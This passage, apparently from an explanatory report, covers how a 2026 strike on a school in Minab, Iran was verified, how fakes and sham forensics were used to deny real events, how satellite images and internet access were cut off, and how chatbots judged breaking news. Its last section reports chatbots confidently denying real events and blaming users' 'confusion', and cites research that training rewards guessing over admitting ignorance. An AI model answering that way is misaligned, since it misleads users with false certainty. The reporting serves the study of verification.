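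The photograph can be checked against other records of the cemetery, without relying on how it looks. A satellite image taken on 1 March, less than 24 hours after the strike, shows that workers had begun preparing the ground in one plot. Iranian state media released a video of the digging on 2 March, and an aerial picture published that day shows at least 100 new grave sites. Photographs from the funerals on 3 March show crowds standing beside the graves. Another satellite image, from 4 March, shows rows of fresh graves in the same plot.

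The satellite images are the most useful of these records because they came from Planet Labs, an American company, while the rest came largely from Iranian media. Even for a hoax, Iran would have had to dig the graves for them to appear in the images. Researchers could still buy recent images of Minab in early March, before restrictions tightened.

Pictures taken from above can't rule out that Iran dug the graves and left them empty, and Human Rights Watch could not verify that all 100 held victims of the school strike. But it found 14 caskets in the graves in one funeral photograph. It also matched names on an official list of the dead to names on caskets and body bags, and found others in a list published by Iran's gymnastics federation. The claim that children are buried there therefore rests on names as well as pictures.

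Meanwhile, a fake picture of the burials, showing parents leaning over rows of body bags, circulated alongside the real ones. The British MP Zarah Sultana was among those who shared it. Full Fact consulted Siwei Lyu, a specialist in digital forensics, who noticed that several shrouds had the same portrait, that other portraits were smears without faces, and that bodies farther back had more portraits on them. The account that posted the earliest copy Full Fact could find said it had shared the AI-generated photo "symbolically to reflect the scale of the tragedy".

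That explanation may well be sincere, but the picture helped anyone who wanted to deny the strike. As with the fake pictures of Maduro's capture, exposing it did not affect the evidence for the real event.

Airwars notes that Mehr News, a semi-official Iranian agency, posted what appear to be AI-generated portraits of children who died, such as one of a girl smiling as she runs on a race track. The girl was a real person who did die. Mehr also released some of the most important footage of the attack, and the synthetic pictures gave doubters who found them a reason to be more suspicious of that footage too.

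### How many people died?

Different sources gave different death tolls, and some deniers treat such differences as a sign of invention. Most of them have ordinary explanations.

| Source | Date | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iranian Red Crescent, in New Lines Magazine | 28 February | at least 108 |
| Iranian Red Crescent, in New Lines Magazine | 1 March | 153 |
| United Nations report, in DW | by 4 March | about 150 |
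| Iranian state media, in Human Rights Watch | 4 March | 168 |
| Iranian officials, in Reuters | March | 175 in Minab that day |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, in Airwars | 9 April | 156 |
| Airwars' own count | 8 October | at least 157 |

The early figures rose as rescuers cleared the rubble. The figure of 175 covers the whole town, so it may include people killed by missiles elsewhere in it. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said that rescuers could not at first identify about 40 percent of the bodies, which makes double counting likely. After DNA tests, the prosecutor lowered the toll from 168 to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. A government inventing deaths for propaganda would have had little reason to lower the toll.

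Airwars checks official tolls against independent sources. It initially found such sources, including relatives' posts and interviews, for 152 of the 156 victims reported by the prosecutor, and has since raised its minimum to 157 named people, 123 of them children. Its list may count one boy twice, as Amirali Jadavi and Amir Ali Jadavi, but a miscount of one or two would not cast doubt on the strike itself. To invent even one of these children, a forger would have needed prewar photographs and parents, classmates and teachers who remembered the child.

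### Who fired the missiles?

False claims about who was responsible appeared almost at once. Iranian monarchist accounts said that an IRGC rocket had misfired from the neighbouring base, and shared a picture of the supposed launch. New Lines reports that the picture came from Zanjan, about 800 miles away, and showed snow-capped mountains that are not visible from Minab. The next day, monarchists circulated a screenshot of a supposed IRGC confession, which came from a pro-monarchy Telegram channel.

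On 7 March Trump also blamed Iran, saying its munitions were very inaccurate. The damage makes this explanation unlikely. Human Rights Watch found that missiles had hit separate buildings across the compound, often leaving small round holes in the roofs, as accurate guided weapons do. One stray rocket might have hit the school, but it would not have hit seven other buildings as well.

A seven-second video released by Mehr on 8 March shows a missile hitting a building in the compound. Tuquero and Ramirez Uribe (2026), in *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls’ school*, explain how the investigative group Bellingcat checked it. Its researchers compared trees, walls, power poles and cables with satellite images to establish where the camera was and that it pointed towards the school. They estimated the time of day from shadows and found no signs of AI or other alteration. They identified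 the missile as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that no other country fighting in the war is known to have.

AP geolocated the video separately. FactCheck.org's *Without Providing Evidence, Trump Pins School Bombing on Iran* (2026) cites eight munitions experts who told the Washington Post that the missile's shape matched a Tomahawk. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a more cautious specialist, Jeffrey Lewis, who thought the missile looked consistent with a Tomahawk but the video was too poor to identify it precisely. Trump responded that many countries have Tomahawks, including Iran, but there is no evidence that Iran has any. Britain and Australia have bought them, and the US has approved sales to Japan and the Netherlands, but none of the four was fighting in this war.

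The video does not show the missile that hit the school. Smoke was already rising from the school's direction when the filmed missile landed, and researchers inferred that the smoke and the missile came from the same attack. Later work complicated that inference. Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* analysed two further videos and used the shadows in them to establish that time had passed between the strikes. The research group Forensic Architecture dated the first wave to about 11:20, when nine strikes landed in a minute and a half and the fourth hit the school. Its researcher Samaneh Moafi said in Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be “AI* (2026) that the recognisable Tomahawks belong to a second wave, which came while families and rescuers were at the site.

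The best-known evidence about who was responsible therefore shows a later strike on a different building. Photographs of missile fragments near the school provide some evidence about who struck the school itself. The New York Times found a US Defense Department code on some of the fragments, and specialists who work with Airwars identified remnants as parts of a Tomahawk. But Iranian media and an Iranian individual had published these photographs, and somebody could have moved fragments from elsewhere in the compound. In March the arms specialist N. R. Jenzen-Jones said that investigators would need to examine the remnants to be more certain, and no independent agency had yet reached the site.

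The most persuasive evidence came from American officials and did not depend on any picture. Reuters reported on 5 March, three days before the Tomahawk video appeared, that US military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible. On 11 March the New York Times reported that a preliminary inquiry had reached that conclusion. Its sources said officers had used intelligence from before the school was separated from the base. These officials were anonymous, but they had no obvious reason to invent an American mistake. In May Admiral Bradley Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, told Congress on the record that his staff had examined 39 alleged incidents and that only the one in Minab "correlated with a US strike". General Dan Caine had said in March that the first American strikes were in the south, and Israel said it knew of no Israeli strike in the area.

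Cooper stopped short of accepting responsibility. In October Airwars still listed the official US position as "under investigation" and graded American involvement as likely. It would change that grade only after an official statement. Because the grade depends on public admissions, readers can be more confident of American involvement than "likely" suggests.

### "AI-generated"

In a mid-July interview with Trump, Trey Yingst of Fox News mentioned pictures of fragments that appeared to come from Tomahawks and asked whether old intelligence or a mistake could have led to the strike. According to the transcript from Democracy Now!, Trump agreed that it was possible, but added that "it's also possible that those images that you have are AI-generated". *Trump Still Won't Admit the US Is Responsible for the Minab School Massacre* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes more of the interview, in which Trump says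 missiles were flying everywhere and that he doesn't know how anybody could say the US had fired the one that hit the school.

Trump questioned pictures of fragments to cast doubt on who was responsible for hitting the school. He did not deny that missiles had hit it. His claim was narrower than a headline about "images of the bombed school" suggests, and it's fairly easy to test by judging responsibility without those pictures.

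Suppose someone began with even odds that the US was responsible, the fragments multiply those odds by 10, and the pattern of damage, the Tomahawk video and the officials' statements together multiply them by 200 (the figures are invented). The probability that the US was responsible is then 99.95 percent. If every photograph of a fragment is worthless, it is still 99.5 percent. Trump would have had to explain the rest of the evidence too, including his own admiral's testimony.

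He benefited from the claim without offering any sign that any of the pictures was synthetic. OECD's *Trump Claims AI-Generated Images May Fabricate Evidence of Minab School Attack*, an entry in a public database of possible AI harms, recorded his remark as an AI "hazard" because AI might have been used to fabricate images of the attack. The same database had described Netanyahu's real videos as suspected deepfakes.

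### Heatmaps and error levels

Trump gave no evidence for his remark. Other people dismissed authentic pictures by citing what looked like laboratory results. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) examines two examples from March 2026.

On 1 March a strike hit Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran. Erfan Kouchari photographed the victims for a state-affiliated news agency, and The Telegraph and The Guardian later published his pictures. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist then posted coloured "heatmaps" of the photographs, along with answers from two chatbots, and concluded that the pictures were all very likely AI-generated.

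A heatmap only displays numbers as colours. In image forensics, a program may calculate how unusual each part of a picture is and colour the unusual parts red, which can help to find a patch that somebody has pasted in or painted over. Programs that detect wholly AI-generated pictures usually give one score for the whole image, because every part has the same origin. Nikos Sarris, a researcher who reviewed the Niloofar heatmaps, said they did not pick out any meaningful flaw. İlke Demir, who runs a company that traces the origins of media, thought the heatmaps were themselves AI-generated. Their colour scale was labelled "Low / High / Map", which makes no sense.

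Kouchari responded by posting his original photographs beside the heavily edited versions that had circulated. Both sets showed the same three people in the same positions. He wrote that he didn't expect even raw files to persuade his accusers, and later deleted the post. His editing may have made matters worse, since some photo filters use AI and can cause errors in detection software without changing what the picture shows.

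A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had captured the scene seconds later from another position, with different victims in view. That is much better evidence than a heatmap. Because two cameras protect against one photographer inventing a scene, anlen and Alimardani are mostly right to call it independent corroboration. But the same wire service distributed both men's work, so someone who suspected the service would want a third source, such as a resident's phone video.

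On 9 March, The New York Times published a photograph of crowds in Tehran after Mojtaba Khamenei became Supreme Leader. An X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute said the picture was "fabricated" and presented an error level analysis as proof. Its thread got more than 600,000 views.

Error level analysis measures how a picture responds to compression. The JPEG format saves space by discarding detail, and a picture loses a little more each time someone saves it. An analyst saves the picture again at a known quality and subtracts the result from the version being tested. An object pasted in from another file may have a different compression history and stand out in the difference. Sharp edges and fine textures also stand out in genuine photographs, so the analyst has to compare edges with similar edges and textures with similar textures. The method does not show whether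 a camera or an AI system made the picture.

The journalist Craig Silverman found that the institute had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, with Instagram's buttons and text still around the photograph, rather than the newspaper's file. Instagram had already processed the photograph, and the screenshot saved it again as a new file, so the error levels mostly reflected this copying. A genuine photograph and a synthetic one would have produced similar results, so the likelihood ratio of the result is about 1.

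The account also posted a "normal map" of the screenshot. In computer graphics, normal maps control how light falls on a three-dimensional surface. Applied to a flat photograph, the technique only turns changes in brightness into colours. Silverman calls such displays "forensic cosplay". The New York Times replied that the analysis misrepresented how compression normally behaves, but anlen and Alimardani report that by then the accusation had taken hold in Iranian communities abroad.

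Someone can also add a flaw to a genuine picture to make it look fake. In April 2024 an unknown person used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza, and people shared the altered version as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were synthetic. Tal Hagin found the original. The extra leg showed that someone had tampered with that copy, but it was no evidence either way about whether the man was hurt.

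### Is an interval of doubt enough?

Alimardani and Rigot argue that an AI-generated lie can succeed even after investigators expose it, because such lies "only have to create an interval of doubt". By the time a correction appears, people have already wondered whether a massacre was staged or a grieving mother was an actor, and they find the true account less credible.

Investigators established the main facts of the Minab school strike despite doubts about it. They had located the school by 2 March, and satellite images had recorded the graves by 4 March. Human Rights Watch published its reconstruction on 7 March, the Tomahawk video followed on 8 March, and by 11 March the New York Times had reported the preliminary American finding. Within two weeks of the strike, anyone with access to these reports could know that missiles had hit a working school, that many children had died, and that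 the US was very probably responsible. The exact death toll and the order of the strikes took longer to determine.

Alimardani and Rigot are more concerned with what audiences believe, and the Minab case neither supports nor refutes their claims about that. They give no figures for how many people thought the graves were fake, or how many still thought so after the checks. The accounts that called the photograph AI-generated were already hostile to the Iranian government, and might have rejected its evidence even before AI-generated images were common. Russia's supporters, for example, doubted the Bucha killings without mentioning AI.

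AI also did little to sustain the American denial. Trump blamed Iran in March. *Trump says it may never be known who was at fault* (Pamuk and Singh, 2026) reports that by 24 June he was saying nobody might ever know who was at fault. He did not suggest that pictures were AI-generated until July, two days after *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress wanted the military's findings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a CNN source who said that officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened. If so, the Pentagon prolonged the uncertainty by withholding its report, and would have done so even if AI-generated images did not exist.

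The thesis is more convincing where people have to act before anyone can check. Alimardani and Rigot describe how, during the war of June 2025, some Iranians assumed that their government was exaggerating the danger of the strikes until they saw the consequences. Fake emergency alerts circulated beside real ones, so people had to decide whether to leave their homes before an investigation could establish which warnings were genuine.

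It is also more convincing where genuine evidence is scarce. In January 2026 Iranian security forces killed thousands of protesters. Guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained people who had footage of the protests. Some photographs that reached WITNESS showed only blood on a pavement in Shiraz, because raising the phone higher might have attracted attention. A picture of a few square metres of ground contains almost nothing that could be used to geolocate it, and satellite images can't show who shot whom in a crowd.

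In April a pro-Israel commentator, Eyal Yakoby, posted an AI-generated picture of Tehran streets covered in blood and said it showed the January killings. Fact-checkers exposed it, which gave the government a proven fake it could cite against the genuine photographs. A similar fake did little to weaken the evidence for the Minab strike, because investigators had the building, the satellite images, the names and the missile. People trying to document the January killings had to rely much more on lists of the dead, such as the 1,350-page list compiled by the Human Rights Activists News Agency.

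## What can be known when satellite images and internet access are cut off?

Investigators reconstructed the strike on the Minab school within two weeks partly because an American company was still selling new satellite images of Iran in the first days of March 2026. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, said in CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) that without those images such a strike "risks becoming a contested claim rather than a documented event". Satellite images are just as useful for refuting a fabricated event, because an image of a building intact after its supposed destruction proves that it was not destroyed. Governments and companies can cut off satellite images and internet access, and in 2026 several did.

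### How the pictures stopped

Planet Labs, which supplied much of this imagery, has more than 200 satellites that photograph most of the Earth's land about once a day, more often than any other commercial fleet. On 6 March it began delaying new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. Arana (2026), in *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*, reports that the company lengthened the delay to two weeks on 10 March, and CJR adds that it now covered all of Iran. On 4 April, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that Planet would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region indefinitely, because the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do so. This applied to images taken from 9 March onwards. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026) reports that Planet would still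 release some images case by case, if it judged them mission-critical or in the public interest.

Vantor, the other large American provider, was formerly called Maxar, and its images had refuted Russia's account of Bucha. It also limited access, but said that no government had told it to. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* reports that Vantor promised journalists in its press programme no delays on images of Iran, but noted that it had never given news outlets pictures of American or allied forces. So even before the war, the absence of Vantor pictures of a damaged American base in the news was not evidence that the base was undamaged.

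Planet lifted its restrictions in early July. Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026) reports that the company released roughly 250,000 images, which showed destruction at nearly 800 Iranian military sites.

It is unclear whether broad limits on satellite images returned after July. *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), a New York Times opinion video of 11 November, describes a blackout lasting "much of this year". *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (Euronews, 2026), published on 30 November, reports that Planet's limits also affected Gaza and southern Lebanon. Both may partly describe the spring restrictions. Planet has released at least some newer pictures of the Gulf. One of them, taken at a Saudi airport on 18 September, appears with *US blocks satellite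 imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), which also reports that the House Intelligence Committee has asked for a plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts.

### Security or embarrassment?

Planet said it wanted to stop hostile forces from using its images to target allied soldiers and civilians. This is a good reason to delay a picture of aircraft on a runway, because the aircraft may still be there, but a much weaker reason to withhold the picture two months later. Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation at the James Martin Center, told CJR he thought a two-week delay was enough to solve the targeting problem. He guessed that the government had asked for more because published images had embarrassed it. On 2 March, for example, CNN used satellite images to show a smoking operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed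 six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the strike.

Lair's guess is plausible, but the timing is weak evidence for it. Pictures of a damaged base embarrass the government and also show the enemy what it hit, so officials with either motive would have acted at about the same time. The length of the restriction is better evidence.

CJR also points out that there is no evidence that Iranian forces used images from any American company. This is weak evidence that they didn't, since Iran would hardly announce how it chose its targets. It is more telling that Iran had satellite images of its own, and that in May the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for providing it with more. The restrictions may therefore have hindered journalists more than they hindered Iran.

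American law lets the government order a licensed satellite company to withhold images, a power known as "shutter control" that it has never formally used. Under rules in place since 2020, any restriction is supposed to cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary, but a company can withhold more if it agrees to a voluntary request. Planet had a commercial reason to agree. Michigan Public's *How governments have tried to hide information about the Iran war online* (2026) reports that nearly 60 percent of Planet's revenue in the latest quarter came from defence and intelligence contracts.

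Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, defended official control more broadly. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) quotes him as saying that "open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen". He was talking about Minab, which the Pentagon was officially still investigating seven months later.

### What "no confirmed reports" means in a blackout

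The formula for silence shows how much a blackout matters. Take the careful news agency from earlier, which reports 80 percent of real events and 1 percent of events that never happened. Suppose losing satellite images and local contacts cuts its detection rate to 30 percent, and finding substitutes would raise it to 60 percent (the figures are invented). A reader initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a barracks has been destroyed.

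| Agency's coverage | Detection rate | Likelihood ratio of silence for "it did not happen" | Chance it happened after silence | Likelihood ratio of a report for "it happened" | Chance it happened after a report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 80% | 5 | 2% | about 80 | 90% |
| Partly restored | 60% | 2.5 | 4% | about 60 | 87% |
| Cut off | 30% | 1.4 | 7% | about 30 | 77% |

When the agency is cut off, "no confirmed reports" is very weak evidence that nothing happened. A reader who thought there was a 10 percent chance that the event happened should now think the chance is about 7 percent. If she doesn't know that coverage has fallen, she will think it is about 2 percent.

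A report is weaker evidence than before, because the agency now publishes fewer genuine reports for every false one, but it is still good evidence, raising the chance that the event happened to 77 percent. The blackout mainly makes such reports rarer, so it hinders refuting fabricated events more than proving real ones. A government that denies a real strike also benefits, because it can point out that nobody has confirmed the strike.

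A delay is much less harmful than an indefinite ban. If the missing images arrive after two weeks, the agency's silence is worth 1.4 until then and 5 once the agency has had time to study them. Under an indefinite ban, it stays at 1.4. Even a two-week delay can matter. Strick thinks independent checks are most valuable in the first one to three days after a strike, while people are still arguing about what happened. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at Bellingcat, told GIJN that the delay mostly affects "the level of certainty we can achieve quickly".

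Planet's satellites kept taking pictures while the company withheld them. In May, an outsider might have had no way to check whether a barracks in Bushehr had burned down in April, but in July anyone with access to the archive could check the pictures.

### Iran's internet shutdown

People on the ground recorded much less. During the war of June 2025, Iranians reported the strikes widely on social media, and the government began restricting them only towards the second week. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told Michigan Public that the full blackout began with the protests at the start of 2026 and continued into the war with the United States and Israel. By May, CJR was calling it the longest in history.

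The shutdown hid some events more than others, because pro-government Telegram channels still published plenty of video. The Iranian government wanted the world to see foreign strikes on schools, but not its own forces shooting protesters. Suppose these channels would show 90 percent of such strikes and 5 percent of such shootings (again, invented figures). Their silence would then divide the odds that a rumoured strike happened by 10, but the odds that a rumoured shooting happened by only about 1.05. So even in a near-total blackout, a reader can reasonably doubt a rumoured American strike on a school if no Iranian channel has mentioned it.

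The same reasoning applies to the killings of January 2026, when guards at checkpoints were searching phones for footage. Recordings had so little chance of getting out that the lack of footage from a particular town is almost no evidence that nobody died there. Each well-documented name on a list of the dead helps to establish a minimum death toll, but a person may be missing from the list because their relatives were offline or afraid to speak. Some videos may still be hidden on phones and could come out later, but those that people deleted or never dared to film cannot.

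Governments can also reduce coverage without turning off the internet. In early March, Qatar said it had arrested more than 300 people for filming and for spreading "misleading" information, and police in Abu Dhabi say they have arrested 375 on similar grounds. If a video shows an explosion in a crowded square, the lack of other videos is usually a reason to doubt it, but a weaker one in a city where filming an explosion can lead to prison.

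### Other ways of looking

Investigators replaced some of what they had lost with sources that differ in what they can detect. They bought images from European, South American and Asian companies, and made more use of Copernicus, the European Union's Earth-observation programme, which publishes images from its Sentinel satellites for free.

| Source | What it can show | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
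| High-resolution images from Airbus and other non-American firms | Damage to a single building | Places where nobody ordered a picture |
| Sentinel-2, which takes ordinary pictures | Destroyed neighbourhoods, tankers, oil spills | Small damage, and anything under cloud |
| Sentinel-1, which uses radar | Changes to buildings, even at night or through cloud | Small damage, and what caused a change |
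| Weather and science satellites | Smoke plumes and large fires | Explosions that start no lasting fire |
| Ship-tracking signals | Ships that broadcast their position | Ships that switch off the signal or send a false one |

Airbus, a French supplier, charges a few hundred dollars for one high-resolution satellite image. Buying single images is a good way to check a bounded claim, such as whether a particular bridge is standing. It can't replace a fleet that photographs everything every day, because the buyer has to know where to look before ordering. Planet's routine coverage also helped Bellingcat find events nobody had reported, and a claim that nothing happened anywhere in a province depends on that kind of coverage.

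Radar satellites send out pulses and record the echoes. A collapsed building reflects the pulses differently from an intact one, so comparing radar images from before and after a strike can reveal likely damage. Bellingcat built a tool that does this for Iran and the Gulf with Sentinel-1 data. For an investigation of Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran, Chris Osieck and his colleagues modelled the smoke and wind using images from weather and science satellites, then combined the results with geolocated videos. This is a strong check because someone who fakes a video on the ground can't change the smoke in a weather satellite's images. Some of these satellites also measure heat, which can reveal a large fire at night.

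Ship tracking is better at showing that a vessel was somewhere than that it wasn't. isstracker.pl's *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* describes shipping firms looking for vessels that had "gone dark" by turning off their transponders. An area that looks empty on a tracking map may therefore still contain a ship. Flight-tracking sites have the same weakness, since military crews can switch off their transponders too.

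Free images were also subject to political pressure. In July, at the request of the United States, the European Union announced a 24-hour delay on Sentinel images of part of the Gulf of Oman, but it declared the decision void two weeks later. In late October, Bellingcat revealed that since March Copernicus had been publishing images of Gaza City, the Israeli coast and part of the West Bank more than a day late. AFP's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026) reports that the European Commission then admitted to "restrictive measures" but would not confirm which places they covered.

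A day's delay in getting satellite images hardly matters to an investigation that takes weeks. Keeping the delay secret does more harm, because people who don't know about it may take an image that hasn't arrived yet as evidence that there was nothing to see.

### Satellite images that need checking themselves

Iran released its own satellite images, which it said showed more than a hundred successful strikes on facilities used by the United States and its partners. It had an obvious motive to exaggerate. Washington Post reporters laid the images over the latest high-resolution Planet images they could get and over newer, lower-resolution ones from Copernicus.

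Comparison with the Planet pictures showed whether the buildings were in the right places, but a forger could have passed that check by starting from an old picture of the base, as somebody did with the gate of Evin prison. The Copernicus images were a stronger check because they showed the same sites after the strikes and Iran had no control over them. The reporters concluded that the Iranian images appeared to be genuine. They counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 American military sites, far more than anyone had publicly acknowledged. Ten of the damaged structures they found did not appear in Iran's images, although the government was eager to publicize its hits. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, said that recent Planet images would have allowed a more precise analysis and full confidence that the Iranian images were real.

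AI systems can now generate satellite images. In *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, Brumfiel (2026) reports that Google paused its plans in July after journalists, human rights advocates and open-source analysts objected. His article includes an AI-generated picture of several fires on and near Kharg Island, Iran's main oil hub.

Anyone who presented that picture as real would be fairly easy to refute. A NASA satellite photographed fires in the United Arab Emirates in March, and Reuters used Sentinel images to identify a suspected oil spill near Kharg in May. Several large fires on the island would probably show up in the same sources, so a clear, smokeless image of it from that day would be strong evidence that there were no such fires. A fake that showed one hole in a hangar roof would be much harder to expose, because the free images are too coarse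 to show the hole. An investigator would want a genuine high-resolution picture of the same roof from the same week for comparison. From April until July, Planet's customers could not routinely get one for anywhere in Iran.

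## Can AI chatbots tell whether an event happened?

Anyone on X can reply to a post and ask Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether it is true. For *Fact-check? True!*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. Grok typically answered within a minute. X's other check, Community Notes, appeared on only 3.3 percent of the posts they analysed, typically more than seven hours after the first question to Grok.

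### "No matching original video"

On 13 March 2026, the day after Netanyahu's press conference by video link, Grok told an X user that the footage was AI-generated. In the answer, which Chowdhury reproduces, Grok cited the supposed sixth finger and added that no matching original from the French channel BFM TV or any mainstream outlet "turns up in searches".

The second reason is an argument from silence, so its strength depends on how likely those searches were to find the briefing if it was genuine. Lead Stories gave its search terms for the video of Trump with giants, but Grok's answer gave neither its search terms nor the sites it had covered, so readers could not judge how likely that was. The full briefing was on the Israeli Government Press Office's YouTube channel, which PolitiFact linked to. Wack and Warren found that 59.8 percent of Grok's answers referred to unnamed reports or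 searches, 30.4 percent named a source or gave a link, and the rest offered no evidence.

Grok made the same mistake about the café video two days later. IBTimes UK's *'Proof-Of-Life' Or Deepfake?* (2026) quotes Grok's answer that "nothing like this real event exists". NewsX (2026) quotes a follow-up in which Grok wrote that it was "100% sure" and that no such event "was reported anywhere". But the café had posted its own pictures of the visit that day. Part of the evidence Grok cited was the post it had been asked about, which called the clip unreleased AI.

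Other users got correct answers. NDTV (2026) quotes one in which Grok explained the sixth finger as an optical illusion. The Northeast Herald (2026) quotes Grok's reply to a question on 15 March, which referred to the Press Office's full footage. Grok could therefore find the original it had failed to find two days earlier.

DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined Grok's inconsistent answers about an AI-generated video in June 2025. The video, which supposedly showed a wrecked airport in Tel Aviv, had reached 6.8 million views, and Grok answered 312 requests to check it. Before a Community Note appeared, 31 percent of its answers wrongly confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Others called the video fake or placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Grok sometimes gave contradictory answers within the same minute.

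Each user normally sees one answer. If each answer had an independent 31 percent chance of confirming the video, someone who asked five times would have an 84 percent chance of getting at least one confirmation to screenshot. A screenshot of a chatbot's answer is therefore very weak evidence when the person sharing it could have asked repeatedly.

Grok's answers improved once it began citing the Community Note, which it did 67 times. The improvement came from the people who wrote the note, and a bad note can mislead a chatbot just as easily. DFRLab also found that Grok responded consistently to a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In more than 170 answers, it replied that it could not verify the claim.

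### Denying that Maduro had been captured

WIRED asked the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with the AI search service Perplexity, why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. It asked shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time on 3 January 2026, more than four hours after Trump announced the capture. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes WIRED's report. Claude and Gemini answered correctly. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, adds that it then blamed the user's supposed confusion on things like "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation". Perplexity also rejected the premise, and gave Maduro as president "as of late 2025".

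A language model learns from text that its developers collected before a cutoff date. The cutoff for the ChatGPT version in WIRED's test was September 2024, about 16 months before the raid. Text from 2024 can't contain reports of an event in 2026, so the lack of reports in it has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the silence of the smoke alarm with no battery.

Chatbots can make up for this by searching the web, but CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) explains that they don't do so for every question. Searching is slow and expensive, so an automated system decides when it is necessary. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, it searched and answered correctly, which suggests that on 3 January it had failed to search when it should have. The comparison is imperfect because the web had two more days of coverage by then and OpenAI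 may have reacted to WIRED's article. Perplexity's spokesman said its error occurred because its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computing power on it.

EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) documents similar mistakes by chatbots in May and June 2025. Copilot named Francis as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they had not been and suggested the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

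Developers can't fix this simply by making chatbots less willing to reject a question's premise. In July 2026, researchers asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all of them correctly rejected the premise. "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" and "Why did the United States capture Maduro?" have the same form, and a chatbot needs current information to know which premise is false.

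A chatbot that lacks the information to tell whether an event happened could say so. The assistants in the EBU and BBC study declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. A possible explanation, from OpenAI research cited in the study, is that training and testing reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 10 percent chance of being right scores better on average by guessing. The same incentive favours answering "that didn't happen" over saying "my information ends in September 2024".

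### Real graves, wrong country

In March 2026, people asked chatbots about an authentic photograph of graves dug for the victims of the Minab school strike. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* (2026), an entry based on a Guardian article, records that Gemini and Grok identified it as showing a disaster in Turkey or Indonesia, although satellite images placed the graves in Minab.

Wrongly attributing the picture to another place can do more harm than failing to find its source, because it seems to rule out Minab. Someone who finds an original by reverse image search can show it to others, who can compare the two pictures grave by grave, but a chatbot can name a place and a disaster without producing an earlier picture. In this case, no earlier picture could have existed because the graves were new.

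A chatbot can give a very specific origin for a video and still be wrong. In a trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims just before publishing its own articles on them. One claim was that a video of a fire near Glasgow Central station showed an attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT wrongly matched the video to footage that an Israeli outlet had supposedly posted on 26 October 2024, and named a street in Tel Aviv. A Gemini model also wrongly dated the video to October 2024.

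These errors probably arise partly because the models match pictures by resemblance. Rows of fresh graves look much the same in many countries, and a well-known older disaster has far more pictures online than a new one. In the same trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a traffic jam in Armenia as the Burning Man festival in Nevada. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts rather than the image and video files. Some models may therefore have based their answers on a link or caption without processing the picture.

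The trial also produced the opposite error. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral as real.

### How often are chatbots wrong?

Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that 10 percent of respondents to an international survey now use chatbots for news. Several organisations have audited the answers chatbots give. In the broadest study, by the EBU and BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated answers in 14 languages. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) reports an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study by Forum AI. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes the test that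 included the monastery.

| Audit | When | Systems | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EBU and BBC | May–June 2025 | Free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini (2.5 Flash), Copilot and Perplexity | 45% of 2,709 answers had a significant problem; 20% had a significant problem with accuracy |
| NewsGuard, in beSpacific | August 2025 | Leading chatbots | Repeated false claims 35% of the time |
| Full Fact | Five months from February 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro; Grok 4; ChatGPT 5 | 39 major errors |
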